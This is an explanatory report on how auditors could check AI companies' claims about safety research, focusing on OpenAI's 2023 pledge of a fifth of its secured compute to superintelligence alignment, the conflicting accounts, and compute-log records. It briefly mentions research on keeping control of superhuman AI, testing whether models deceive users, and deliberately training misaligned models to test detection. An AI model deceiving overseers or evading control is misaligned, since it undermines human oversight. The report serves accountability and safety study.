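# Records for checking an AI company's claims about its safety research

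## What a safety label claims and what an audit can test

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes tests of whether a model deceives its users, tools that detect misuse, and methods for keeping control of systems more capable than their operators. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company decides which of its people, projects and papers to call safety research. A safety label is a company's statement that a person, project, computing job or paper belongs in that category. Outsiders mostly have to take these labels on trust.

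Suppose a company says that a fifth of its compute goes to safety, or that a hundred of its engineers work on safety, and an outsider wants to check. Compute is the computing capacity a company can use, which can be counted in chips or chip-hours. OpenAI made a promise of this kind about its compute in 2023, and the company and press reports disagree about whether OpenAI kept it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' plans for managing severe risks and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. Companies could already avoid some of this vagueness. One that adopted every leading practice now in use among its peers would score 54 percent on the review's scale, three times the current median.

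### What the company is claiming

A company that says "a fifth of our compute goes to safety" is claiming that the chips exist, that it ran them during the period in question, that it ran them on the jobs it calls safety jobs, and that those jobs are actually safety work.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A company may count chips that it has ordered but not yet received. Chips may sit idle as spares or in racks that nobody has switched on. A safety team may lend half of its allotment to a product launch, or use all of it on work that most people would call product development. Headcounts have the same problem. A hundred people can be on the payroll, busy, and working on exactly the projects the company lists, and it can still be disputed whether those are safety projects.

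The earlier claims are familiar to financial auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies, classes them as claims of "existence or occurrence", meaning that assets exist at a given date and recorded transactions took place during a given period. An auditor can check such claims by counting chips and matching jobs to dates. Whether a job counts as safety research is a question of classification, which an auditor can't settle without a definition of safety research.

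### Topic, purpose or effect

Safety research has three plausible definitions. Work counts by topic if it is about a safety subject, such as detecting deception in models. It counts by purpose if the people who began it wanted to reduce some harm. It counts by effect if it improves safety more than it improves capability, meaning what the system can do.

A project that trains a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully counts as safety research by topic, because a model that ignores its instructions is a standard safety concern. Whether it counts by purpose depends on why the team started it. If the team was responding to customers who complained that the chatbot kept making mistakes in their spreadsheets, it does not count. It probably does not count by effect either, because a chatbot that follows instructions better is a better product. Work that makes a system both safer and more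 capable or easier to sell is dual-purpose work, and a company that wants to report a large amount of safety research has an incentive to include it.

Dean and Larsen (2026) use a very strict version of the effect criterion in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose slowing AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research, and they count as capabilities compute anything with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as no company can use its supposedly harmless compute to make large capability gains.

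That test seems right for a plan to slow capabilities, since misfiling some good safety work does the plan little harm. It is a harsh test of whether a company does safety research, because it can exclude the company's most useful work on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with getting systems to do what people intend. It can also count a project as safety research when the project adds nothing to capability or safety. Larsen and Dean (2026) write of "safety research (non-capabilities R&D)" as if the two were the same, in a post also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. An auditor of safety labels should distinguish safety research from other work that doesn't advance capabilities.

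A company could publish quite different figures for its safety research share without lying, depending on the definition it chooses. Dean and Larsen made up a sample disclosure to illustrate their plan, in which an imaginary company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and development, 4 percent on other research and development, 4 percent on safeguard classifiers (programs that watch for misuse) and 19 percent on serving customers, while 7 percent stands idle. By effect, the safety research share is at most the 4 percent spent on other research and development. Adding the classifiers, which are safety work by topic and by purpose but hardly research, raises it to 8 percent. Dividing the original 4 percent by research compute alone, leaving out customers and idle chips, gives about 6 percent. Counting by topic would also add an unknown part of the 64 percent.

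So an auditor has to settle on the criterion before opening any records. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to pick whichever definition gives the expected answer. The criterion also determines which records to ask for. Titles and abstracts are enough to judge topic, but judging purpose takes a document from the project's start, and judging effect takes evidence of what became of the results, such as whether the company used them to train its next product. If the company gave a definition when it made its claim, the auditor should hold it to that one. If it didn't, the auditor has to choose one, say so at the top, and preferably report the figure under the other definitions too.

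### The records

Four kinds of record bear on a safety label.

- Job titles, in staff lists, organisation charts and public profiles, show whom a company describes as safety staff. They are easy to collect and give little idea of what anyone did last month.
- A project charter is the document that a team writes at a project's start to state its purpose, plan and measure of success. Of the four, it comes closest to recording why the work began.
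- A compute allocation log shows how much compute each team or project asked for, received and used, and when. Each job in it carries an account tag, the team or project name to which the company charges the chips.
- Publication records are the papers, preprints and posts that a company has released, with their dates and authors. Anyone can read them, but they cover only the work that the company chose to show.

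An account tag is only a name, and whoever launches the job may get to choose it. Dean and Larsen therefore want the log to also record each research job's owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, the AI agent that launched it, if one did, and pointers to any jobs it started. If a job tagged "alignment" runs code that prepares training data for the company's next flagship model, the code and pointers might reveal this even though the tag would not.

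### When to believe a record

When auditors rely on information from the company they are auditing, the PCAOB requires them to test whether the information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. For safety labels, it helps to divide these checks further.

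The date of a record affects how strongly it supports a claim about a project's purpose. A charter written in January, before the project ran its first job, is good evidence. A project description written in June, a week after a reporter asked what the project was for, is much weaker evidence, even if it is entirely true.

A record is better evidence when whoever made it had no stake in the answer. A cloud supplier's invoice for chip-hours is better evidence than the safety team's own slide, because the supplier gains nothing from having the work labelled "safety". How the record reaches the auditor also matters. If the company forwards the invoice as a file, the auditor has the company's copy of an outsider's record. Staff guidance from October 2025 on the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current standard on audit evidence, covers how to judge external information that a company provides in electronic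 form.

An auditor can partly check whether a compute log is complete by adding up its chip-hours. A thousand chips have 336,000 chip-hours available over two weeks. If the log adds up to 280,000, the other 56,000 were either idle or used for work the log doesn't record, and the auditor needs to find out which.

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone could have changed the record afterwards. In a spreadsheet, somebody can change a March job's tag from "pretraining" to "alignment" in November and leave no trace. The old tag remains on record if the log accepts only new entries or the auditor receives a copy every two weeks.

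Finally, the record has to bear on the purpose the company claims. The data centre's electricity bill may do well on all the tests so far, but it is useless here because it would look much the same whether the chips had run alignment experiments or trained a product.

The most independent records, such as invoices and power bills, don't show what the work was for. That information appears mainly in documents written by people who would like the work to count as safety research. Auditors therefore reconcile records, checking one against another that someone made separately. For example, they might find that the charter names the project, that the log shows how many chip-hours were used under the project's tag in the weeks after the charter's date, and that the supplier's invoice matches the log's total. This doesn't prove that the work is safety research, but it does mean that a false story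 would need several people to keep several records consistent.

### Checking from both ends

An auditor can test for overstatement by picking entries from the company's list of safety projects and looking for the charter, jobs and invoice behind each one. This procedure, which accountants call vouching, identifies projects that never ran a job or whose jobs were for something else. To test for omission, the auditor can pick entries from the invoices or the raw log, without regard to their labels, and check that each one is included in the company's published totals. Accountants call this tracing.

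A company that promises a share of its computing to safety can overstate that share by leaving other computing out of its records. Suppose it runs 20,000 of its 100,000 chips on safety work, which is 20 percent. If it also rents 40,000 chips for other work and leaves them out of its log, the true share is 20,000 out of 140,000, or about 14 percent. An auditor who checked only the list of safety projects would find every project in order and miss the omission.

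Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes nearly the same two checks from a policy perspective. He argues that auditors must verify that the compute they can see is split as the company claims, and that no compute runs where they cannot see it. A company that wanted to cheat on almost any rule for slowing AI development would try to defeat one of these checks.

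Dean and Larsen's plan uses both. A company would publish its split, perhaps every two weeks, along with short descriptions of some 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, and a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. A sample of 30 is enough to find large-scale relabelling, where a company calls existing work safety research without changing it. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute, the sample would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time. If they used a fiftieth, it would miss all of them about 55 percent of the time. These odds assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description. The sample can't show how compute outside the log is used, and Dean and Larsen suggest that companies state explicitly that they are not using any of it for capabilities work.

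### A rule that depends on the label

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that AI companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as capability grows further. The research group Epoch AI computes the ECI, a single score, from many benchmark results. The post puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 169. It was published under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026 and drew little attention there.

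The reasoning behind both numbers is rough. The 25 comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing about $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with $3 to 6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd calls arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. It takes seven or eight doublings to get from the hack's damage to Chernobyl's. If danger doubles every 5 ECI points, that means 34 to 39 points above Astra, or a score between 203 and 208. The 5-point figure comes from an old relation between the index and the length of task that models can complete, and ptd admits that treating this as a measure of danger is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". It is also unclear why the share of a reactor's cost that goes into safety should apply to a company's chips.

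The demand is mild by the standards of people who want to slow AI down. Its trigger is just below 210, the score at which one forecasting model predicts AI will outperform top human experts. Stricter plans, such as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, include a temporary halt to improving the most capable models. ptd argues that companies might accept the modest figure and that it would set a precedent.

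Epoch AI, an outsider, computes the score that triggers the duty, but the company itself computes the share of compute that fulfils it. A company that reached 205 with 10 percent of its compute on safety could move another 15 percent to new safety work, or it could relabel another 15 percent of its existing work as safety. Only someone with the charters and the logs could tell the difference. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities compute among the failures that can happen without explicit deception. They want companies to report through a channel where false statements carry penalties, beginning with the safety frameworks that the California law SB 53 requires and moving on to financial disclosures.

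Other current proposals also depend on this distinction. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government prepare incentives to use if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. The incentives would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes automated AI research safer. The cap on capabilities compute that Dean and Larsen want needs the distinction too, because it has to define which work counts as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule that would avoid the distinction by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models and none on improving them, though an auditor would still have to know what the chips were doing.

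*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this calibrated economic model, a company gives up little by promising safety research a fixed share before anyone knows how well that research works, unless the safety work also advances capability. No company has tested this result, but it gives an auditor a reason to report how much of a company's safety share is dual-purpose. Verifying a 25 percent share would also not show whether the extra compute came from customers or from capability research. In the model, if it comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. To find out where it came from, an auditor needs the log for the whole company, before and after the promise.

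thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that since November 2026 four outside assessors have had agreements with OpenAI that give them access to some of its researchers' internal resources.

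## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge: the wording, the reports and the replies

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to the problem the team would work on. By late May 2024 the team no longer existed, and people familiar with its work had told a reporter that it never received anything close to a fifth. Two months later OpenAI told five US senators that it was keeping the promise. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the reporter's sources were describing one team's compute and OpenAI was describing the whole company's.

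### The announcement of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to find out how people could keep control of a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans, which they thought might arrive within the decade. Existing alignment methods relied on people judging what a model did, and Sutskever and Leike expected these methods to fail once models became too clever for people to judge. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

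OpenAI stated the promise about compute twice in its announcement. In the summary at the top, it wrote that it was starting a new team "and dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The summary gives four years as the time for solving the problem but gives no period for the compute. A reader who stopped there would probably conclude that the new team was getting the compute, since it is the only team mentioned in the sentence.

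Further down, they again pledged 20 percent of the compute "secured to date", this time "over the next four years" and for solving superintelligence alignment. They called the Superalignment team their "chief basic research bet", but expected "many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". This longer version commits the compute to a problem without specifying which teams will use it.

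The phrase "secured to date" means that the 20 percent is measured against what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips that it bought in 2025 don't increase the amount promised. But "secured" could mean only the chips that OpenAI was able to use that day, or it could include capacity that a supplier had agreed to deliver later. Sutskever and Leike gave no figure for the total. They also didn't explain whether they meant a fifth of the chips, set aside for four years, or a fifth of some number of chip-hours, which a company can use early, late or evenly.

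They were clearer about what the new team was not for. Its work would be "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias, addiction and other risks. That sentence is about the team's work, not compute, but it shows that in July 2023 OpenAI treated superintelligence alignment as separate from these other safety topics. The distinction matters because the company later described the pledge simply as being for safety.

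Leike posted that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The old team had already been training AI systems to assist human evaluation and to do alignment research, and both lines of work fit the Superalignment plan. Some of the new team's compute would therefore have replaced compute the old team was already using. To work out how much the pledge added, an auditor would need the alignment team's compute usage for June 2023, the month before the pledge.

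Leike, who co-wrote the pledge, also posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", leaving out the words "secured to date". A looser version of the promise was therefore public within days of the original.

### What Fortune's sources described

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported on 21 May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team its promised compute. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, relied on about six people familiar with the team's work. All were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk if they criticised the company.

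According to these sources, OpenAI reassessed its teams' compute budgets every quarter, and Superalignment's share was far below 20 percent. A team that needed more between budgets could request "flex" compute, meaning extra capacity on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

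These details are useful to an auditor because the process they describe would have left records. If the sources are right, those records would include a quarterly budget with an allocation for Superalignment, and probably messages in which the team asked for chips and McGrew said no. The refusals alone wouldn't prove that the company was neglecting the team, because OpenAI may have been refusing nearly everyone, and Kahn doesn't report how other teams fared. The auditor would have to compare the share of Superalignment's requests that OpenAI granted with the share it granted for other teams, such as those working on its next product.

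One source said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

The schedule matters a lot for the headline, which has OpenAI promising the compute and never delivering it. All of the sources agreed that the team had received nothing close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But the same would have been true in May 2024 of a team on the 5 percent schedule, and OpenAI would have been on track. Kahn gives no number for the team's share, though even a rough one could have helped a reader rule out some of these schedules. The report therefore establishes a large shortfall against the most natural reading of the promise but doesn't rule out the more generous readings.

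The six sources probably knew what the team had asked for and received. Six is a decent number for a team that had about 25 people left when OpenAI closed it, although "familiar with" its work could also describe people outside the team. The sources were less likely to know what other teams spent on alignment, and the article contains nothing from them on that.

Five of the sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing. OpenAI soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One source disputed this account and said the team had been short of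 compute from the start.

An auditor needs to know when the shortage began because the timing bears on its cause. If the team had enough computing power until November, the cause may have been the falling-out between Sutskever and Altman. If it was short from its first weeks, OpenAI probably never built the pledge into its budgets. Both accounts could be partly right if an early shortage grew worse. The first two quarterly budgets after 5 July 2023 would help considerably in settling the question.

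### The people who spoke under their own names

Leike resigned in the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his statement of 17 May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that over the previous few months "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that the team's research was getting harder to do.

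Leike co-led the team and must have known its allocation well. His statement is milder than what the anonymous sources said, since "sometimes" struggling could describe most research groups in the industry. He confirms that the team was short of compute, which makes the anonymous account more credible, but Fortune's two reports don't quote him giving a percentage or accusing OpenAI of breaking the pledge.

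Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took their post to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about controlling future ones. He quotes nothing from them about compute. If he read them correctly, they were moving towards the safety work on current models that the 2023 announcement had listed separately from Superalignment.

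OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. It told the remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Goldman and Kahn, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. After that, no team existed whose allocation anyone could compare with the promise. Any later claim that OpenAI was keeping the promise had to rest on work elsewhere in the company, recorded under account tags that outsiders had no list of.

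William Saunders gave a Senate subcommittee a similar account on 17 September 2024 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. He testified that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He didn't mention the 20 percent pledge, and "resources" might include staff as well as chips.

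An outsider can't add these accounts up and say that eight people confirmed the shortfall, because someone who spoke anonymously to Fortune could later have spoken publicly without disclosing it, and so be counted twice. The accounts also all come from people close to the team or critical of the company. They are consistent with each other, and the two named speakers had reputations to lose, but they are still one side's accounts, and a reconciliation needs separately made records.

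### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

U.S. senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions about safety and employment at OpenAI, and asked for answers by 13 August. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its public commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted OpenAI to describe the steps it had taken, was taking or would take. If not, they wanted to know what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to AI safety research.

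Their footnote cited both the 2023 announcement and Fortune's report, but the question doesn't match the announcement very well because it leaves out "secured to date", the four years and superintelligence alignment. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was "no", so a company that answered "yes" never had to give one. It would have been better to ask, whether the answer was "yes" or "no", how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, how much of it the company had since used for aligning superintelligence, and which teams had used it.

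Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that OpenAI had promised at least a fifth of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety, spread over several years. He added that OpenAI had "always intended" the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, whichever team did it, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. In his three sentences on the subject, he did not give the percentage used so far, a total or the names of any teams.

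Altman repeated the point on X on 1 August, writing that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts" throughout the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces the post, which leaves out the word "secured" and any mention of years.

| Version | Amount | Date of the total | Period | Beneficiary | Purpose |
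|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, summary, 5 July 2023 | 20% | July 2023 ("secured to date") | None given for the compute | "This effort", in a sentence introducing the new team | Steering and controlling AI systems much smarter than people |
| Announcement, body, 5 July 2023 | 20% | July 2023 ("secured to date") | Four years | The new team as chief bet, with "many teams" contributing | Superintelligence alignment |
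| Senators' question, 22 July 2024 | 20% | None given | None given | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% | July 2023 ("had secured") | Several years, number not given | Safety efforts across the company | AI safety |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | None given | None given | The entire company | Safety efforts |

Altman's post made the promise larger than it was in the announcement, but also easier to keep. Without "secured", the total could include every chip OpenAI has acquired since 2023. "Safety efforts" covers far more work than superintelligence alignment, and might include work that isn't research, such as monitoring ChatGPT for misuse. Altman may not have meant to change anything. "As we said last july" suggests that he thought he was repeating the old promise, and posts on X are often careless. But a company that wanted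 credit for a big number and freedom in how to reach it would have chosen much the same words.

News coverage made the promise even less clear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* described Kwon as upholding a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, but left out that the promise covered only the resources OpenAI had secured by 2023. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed Altman's "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which OpenAI could satisfy by allocating nothing. An auditor should rely on the company's own statements and, where those differ, on the wording of the original promise.

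### Whether the 2023 text bears out the reply

The announcement gives good support to Kwon's claim that the pledge never belonged to a single team. In its body, Sutskever and Leike dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and then said that they expected many teams to contribute. They also called Superalignment their "chief" bet, which implies that there were others. If they had meant the whole 20 percent for Superalignment, it would be odd to mention other teams directly after the promise.

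The summary supports the other reading, because it mentions the new team and the compute in the same sentence, and "this effort" seems to refer to what the team will do. But a summary leaves out detail, so most auditors would probably rely on the fuller wording.

Kwon's claim about the compute's purpose is much weaker. The 2023 text commits the compute to superintelligence alignment, never to AI safety in general. It lists work on current models, misuse, disinformation and bias as existing work that the new team would add to. If that work counts towards the 20 percent and already used enough compute, OpenAI could have kept its promise on 5 July 2023 without changing anything. A promise that could be kept by relabelling existing work would hardly have needed a new team or an announcement.

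The 2023 text is best read as a pledge to use a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 for work on aligning superintelligence over four years, whichever team does the work. This is broader than Fortune's account, in which OpenAI owed the compute to one team, and narrower than Kwon's. Compute that another team used to test a way of supervising systems smarter than people would count, but compute used to build a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with fraud would not.

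Training with human feedback is harder to classify because it has two uses. Leike's old alignment team treated it as part of its research, and it also makes chatbots better products. OpenAI could argue that using it on a new model is an example of scaling methods "up to deployment". But Sutskever and Leike wrote that the alignment techniques of the time "will not scale to superintelligence", and they started the Superalignment team to find replacements. An auditor who classifies work by purpose should therefore leave out routine human-feedback training and count only work aimed at finding replacements.

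Kwon wrote about what OpenAI "always intended" more than a year after the announcement, after Fortune's report and in answer to a senator's question. By then, both people who wrote the announcement had left the company. A document from the summer of 2023 would be much better evidence, such as a memo telling other teams that they might draw on the 20 percent or a budget dividing the share among them. Fortune's source said that even the Superalignment team never learned how the company would calculate the share. That makes it less likely that a company-wide plan was already in place, though the source may not have known of one.

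OpenAI might say that it always planned to spend most of the compute late. Kwon didn't argue this, but the research plan gives it some support, since Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards. But the early steps also needed compute, including developing a training method and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's tests would catch them. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas. If OpenAI had planned to spend late, its forecasts from 2023 should show the allocation rising in later years, and it could have shown those forecasts to the senators.

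### The 2026 trial

OpenAI's safety teams came up again in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, had sued Altman and Brockman, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. His lawyers called as a witness Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence.

The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Neither this report nor Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports her discussing the 20 percent pledge.

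According to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team and disband Superalignment as well. But Fortune had reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024, and Saunders told the Senate that September that the team no longer existed. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because both of those accounts were given before the end of 2024. Courthouse News reported that Campbell left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams, which fits either date. The date matters because if compute for Superalignment had continued until December 2024, an auditor would have to count seven more months of it.

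KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's mission and money, so the verdict doesn't show whether the company kept its promise about compute. But the lawsuit produced testimony about Brockman's private journal, text messages and emails, while the senators' letter got a three-sentence reply. A court could probably also obtain a quarterly compute budget, which is less personal than a journal, if a case depended on it.

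### The team's share and the company's total

The evidence that Superalignment received much less than a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute is fairly strong. About six people said so, Leike and Saunders described shortages in public, and Kwon didn't contest the point. He argued that the promise covered other teams too, which would be an odd defence if the Superalignment team had received the full amount. None of these people gave a percentage in the statements described here, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was behind even on the slower schedules, as it would have been at 1 percent but not at 8 percent.

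The only evidence that OpenAI as a whole kept the commitment is its own statement. Kwon said in his letter that the company was upholding it, and Fortune's sources could not refute him because they described only one team's budget. His letter is compatible with other teams having done enough work on superintelligence alignment to make up the difference, with OpenAI having counted ordinary safety work, or with OpenAI never having counted anything.

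The four years end on 5 July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can answer any shortfall by saying it will use the rest of the compute later, and nobody can show from the 2023 wording alone that it has broken the pledge. After that date it can no longer give that answer, but an auditor will need usage records going back to July 2023, including those of a team that OpenAI closed in 2024. If the company deletes old logs or merges closed teams' tags with those of other teams, the pledge could become impossible to check at about the time it falls due.

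## Compute allocation logs: recalculating OpenAI's pledge

On the best public estimates, a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had in 2023 is about 1.2 percent of what it was using at the end of 2025, or about 0.3 percent if the company spreads it over four years at 5 percent a year. So OpenAI could have kept the pledge while devoting very little of its compute to alignment, or it could have fallen short of even that amount. To find out which, an auditor would need the records that OpenAI's computing clusters keep of every job.

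### How a shared cluster keeps accounts

A cluster is a large group of chips that many teams share. A scheduler is software that takes jobs from all the teams, starts them when enough chips are free and records what each job used. Slurm, an open-source scheduler, does this on many university and government supercomputers. OpenAI may use different software, but any company that divides chips among teams needs records much like Slurm's.

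The records begin when an administrator creates an account for each team, such as "alignment". The administrator can limit how many chips the account's jobs hold at once or how many chip-hours they use in total. A researcher then submits a job, stating how many chips it needs, how long it may run and which account to charge. If the researcher doesn't name an account, Slurm charges the job to that person's default account.

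Slurm checks the job against the account's limits. A job that would exceed them normally waits in the queue with a short code giving the reason, though administrators can have Slurm reject it immediately. The job starts when enough chips are free and no higher-priority job is ahead of it. Slurm records its start and end times, the chips it held and how it ended, such as completing, crashing or losing its chips to a higher-priority job. Slurm measures usage as chips multiplied by hours, so a job that holds 512 chips for 36 hours counts as 18,432 chip-hours against its account.

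| Field | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | The most the team could use | Whether chips were free when the team wanted them |
| Request | Who asked for how many chips, and when | Requests that people made by message or gave up on |
| Approval or refusal | Whether the job ran, waited or hit a limit | Why a manager set the limit there |
| Account tag | Whose budget paid | What the work was about |
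| Chip type and number | How large the job was | Whether the chips were busy or stalled |
| Start and end times | How many hours the job ran | Whether anyone used the result |
| User and job name | Who launched the job and what they called it | Why they launched it |

None of these fields records the job's purpose. Slurm lets users attach a comment to a job, but the comment is optional and can contain any text.

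The invented log that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their disclosure plan has more fields than Slurm's basic record, but it still doesn't show whether a job was safety research. One job runs train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9 for 96,000 GPU-hours, and another runs evals.py on rl-envs-v2 for 12,400 GPU-hours. Both have the workload type "R&D". The first is probably training a general model. The second could be testing whether a model cheats on its tasks, which is safety work on most definitions, or how well the next product writes code. To find out, an auditor would have to open the files or ask for the project's charter.

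### Budgeted, granted and used

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips and budgets 5,000 of them, or 10 percent, for its alignment team for the quarter. After a month, a product launch needs more compute, and managers cut the team's limit to 3,000. The average limit over the quarter is then about 3,700 chips, or 7 percent. The team's jobs run on only 2,400 chips on average, a little under 5 percent, because some days they wait behind jobs with higher priority and some days nobody has an experiment ready. The chief executive can truthfully say that alignment gets 10 percent, and a team member can truthfully say that it gets about 5, because the first figure is the original budget and the second is what the team's jobs used.

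An auditor should probably count the compute a team used towards the pledge and report the compute it was granted beside that figure. In 2023 OpenAI said it was "dedicating" compute, which sounds more like granting it than using it. But on a shared cluster, an unused grant takes almost no compute from other teams, since the scheduler runs their jobs on the free chips.

This would be unfair to OpenAI if the team had plenty of chips and too few people to use them, which is possible for a team of about 25. The log could settle this, since requests well below the team's limit would mean it was short of staff or ideas, while jobs that kept hitting the limit would mean it was short of chips, as Fortune's sources said.

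Compute logs don't capture much of the decision-making, which happens before anyone submits a job. Core Memory's podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025) introduced Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as someone who helps decide which ideas get compute and who has to rank about 300 internal research projects. If OpenAI keeps dated copies of those rankings, they would be useful alongside the logs. For example, a fall from fortieth in one quarter to two-hundredth in the next would explain a drop in an alignment project's logged compute. However, the podcast came out long after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, so the company may have made these decisions differently in 2023.

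### Estimates of OpenAI's capacity

An outsider can't see the logs but can estimate OpenAI's total compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which computes the capability index described earlier, published estimates of the compute that five AI developers use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a mixture of AI chips can be counted in a single unit.

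The estimates start from OpenAI's statements that its compute drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converts these figures into numbers of chips. OpenAI rents almost all its compute and mostly uses Nvidia chips, so Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at about that time. Epoch then divides the power by what each type of chip draws, including the server around it.

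The model's median for the end of 2025 is 1,743,000, with a 90 percent interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000. Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI's power figures cover. The model gives a 90 percent chance that they cover only the computing equipment and a 10 percent chance that they cover whole data centres, including cooling, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips. It also isn't clear whether OpenAI counted the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably didn't, and that this compute could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

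Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure but matters a lot for 2023. OpenAI reported its power to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the "0.2" for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. That alone puts the 2023 total, on which the pledge depends, between about 77,000 and 129,000 H100-equivalents.

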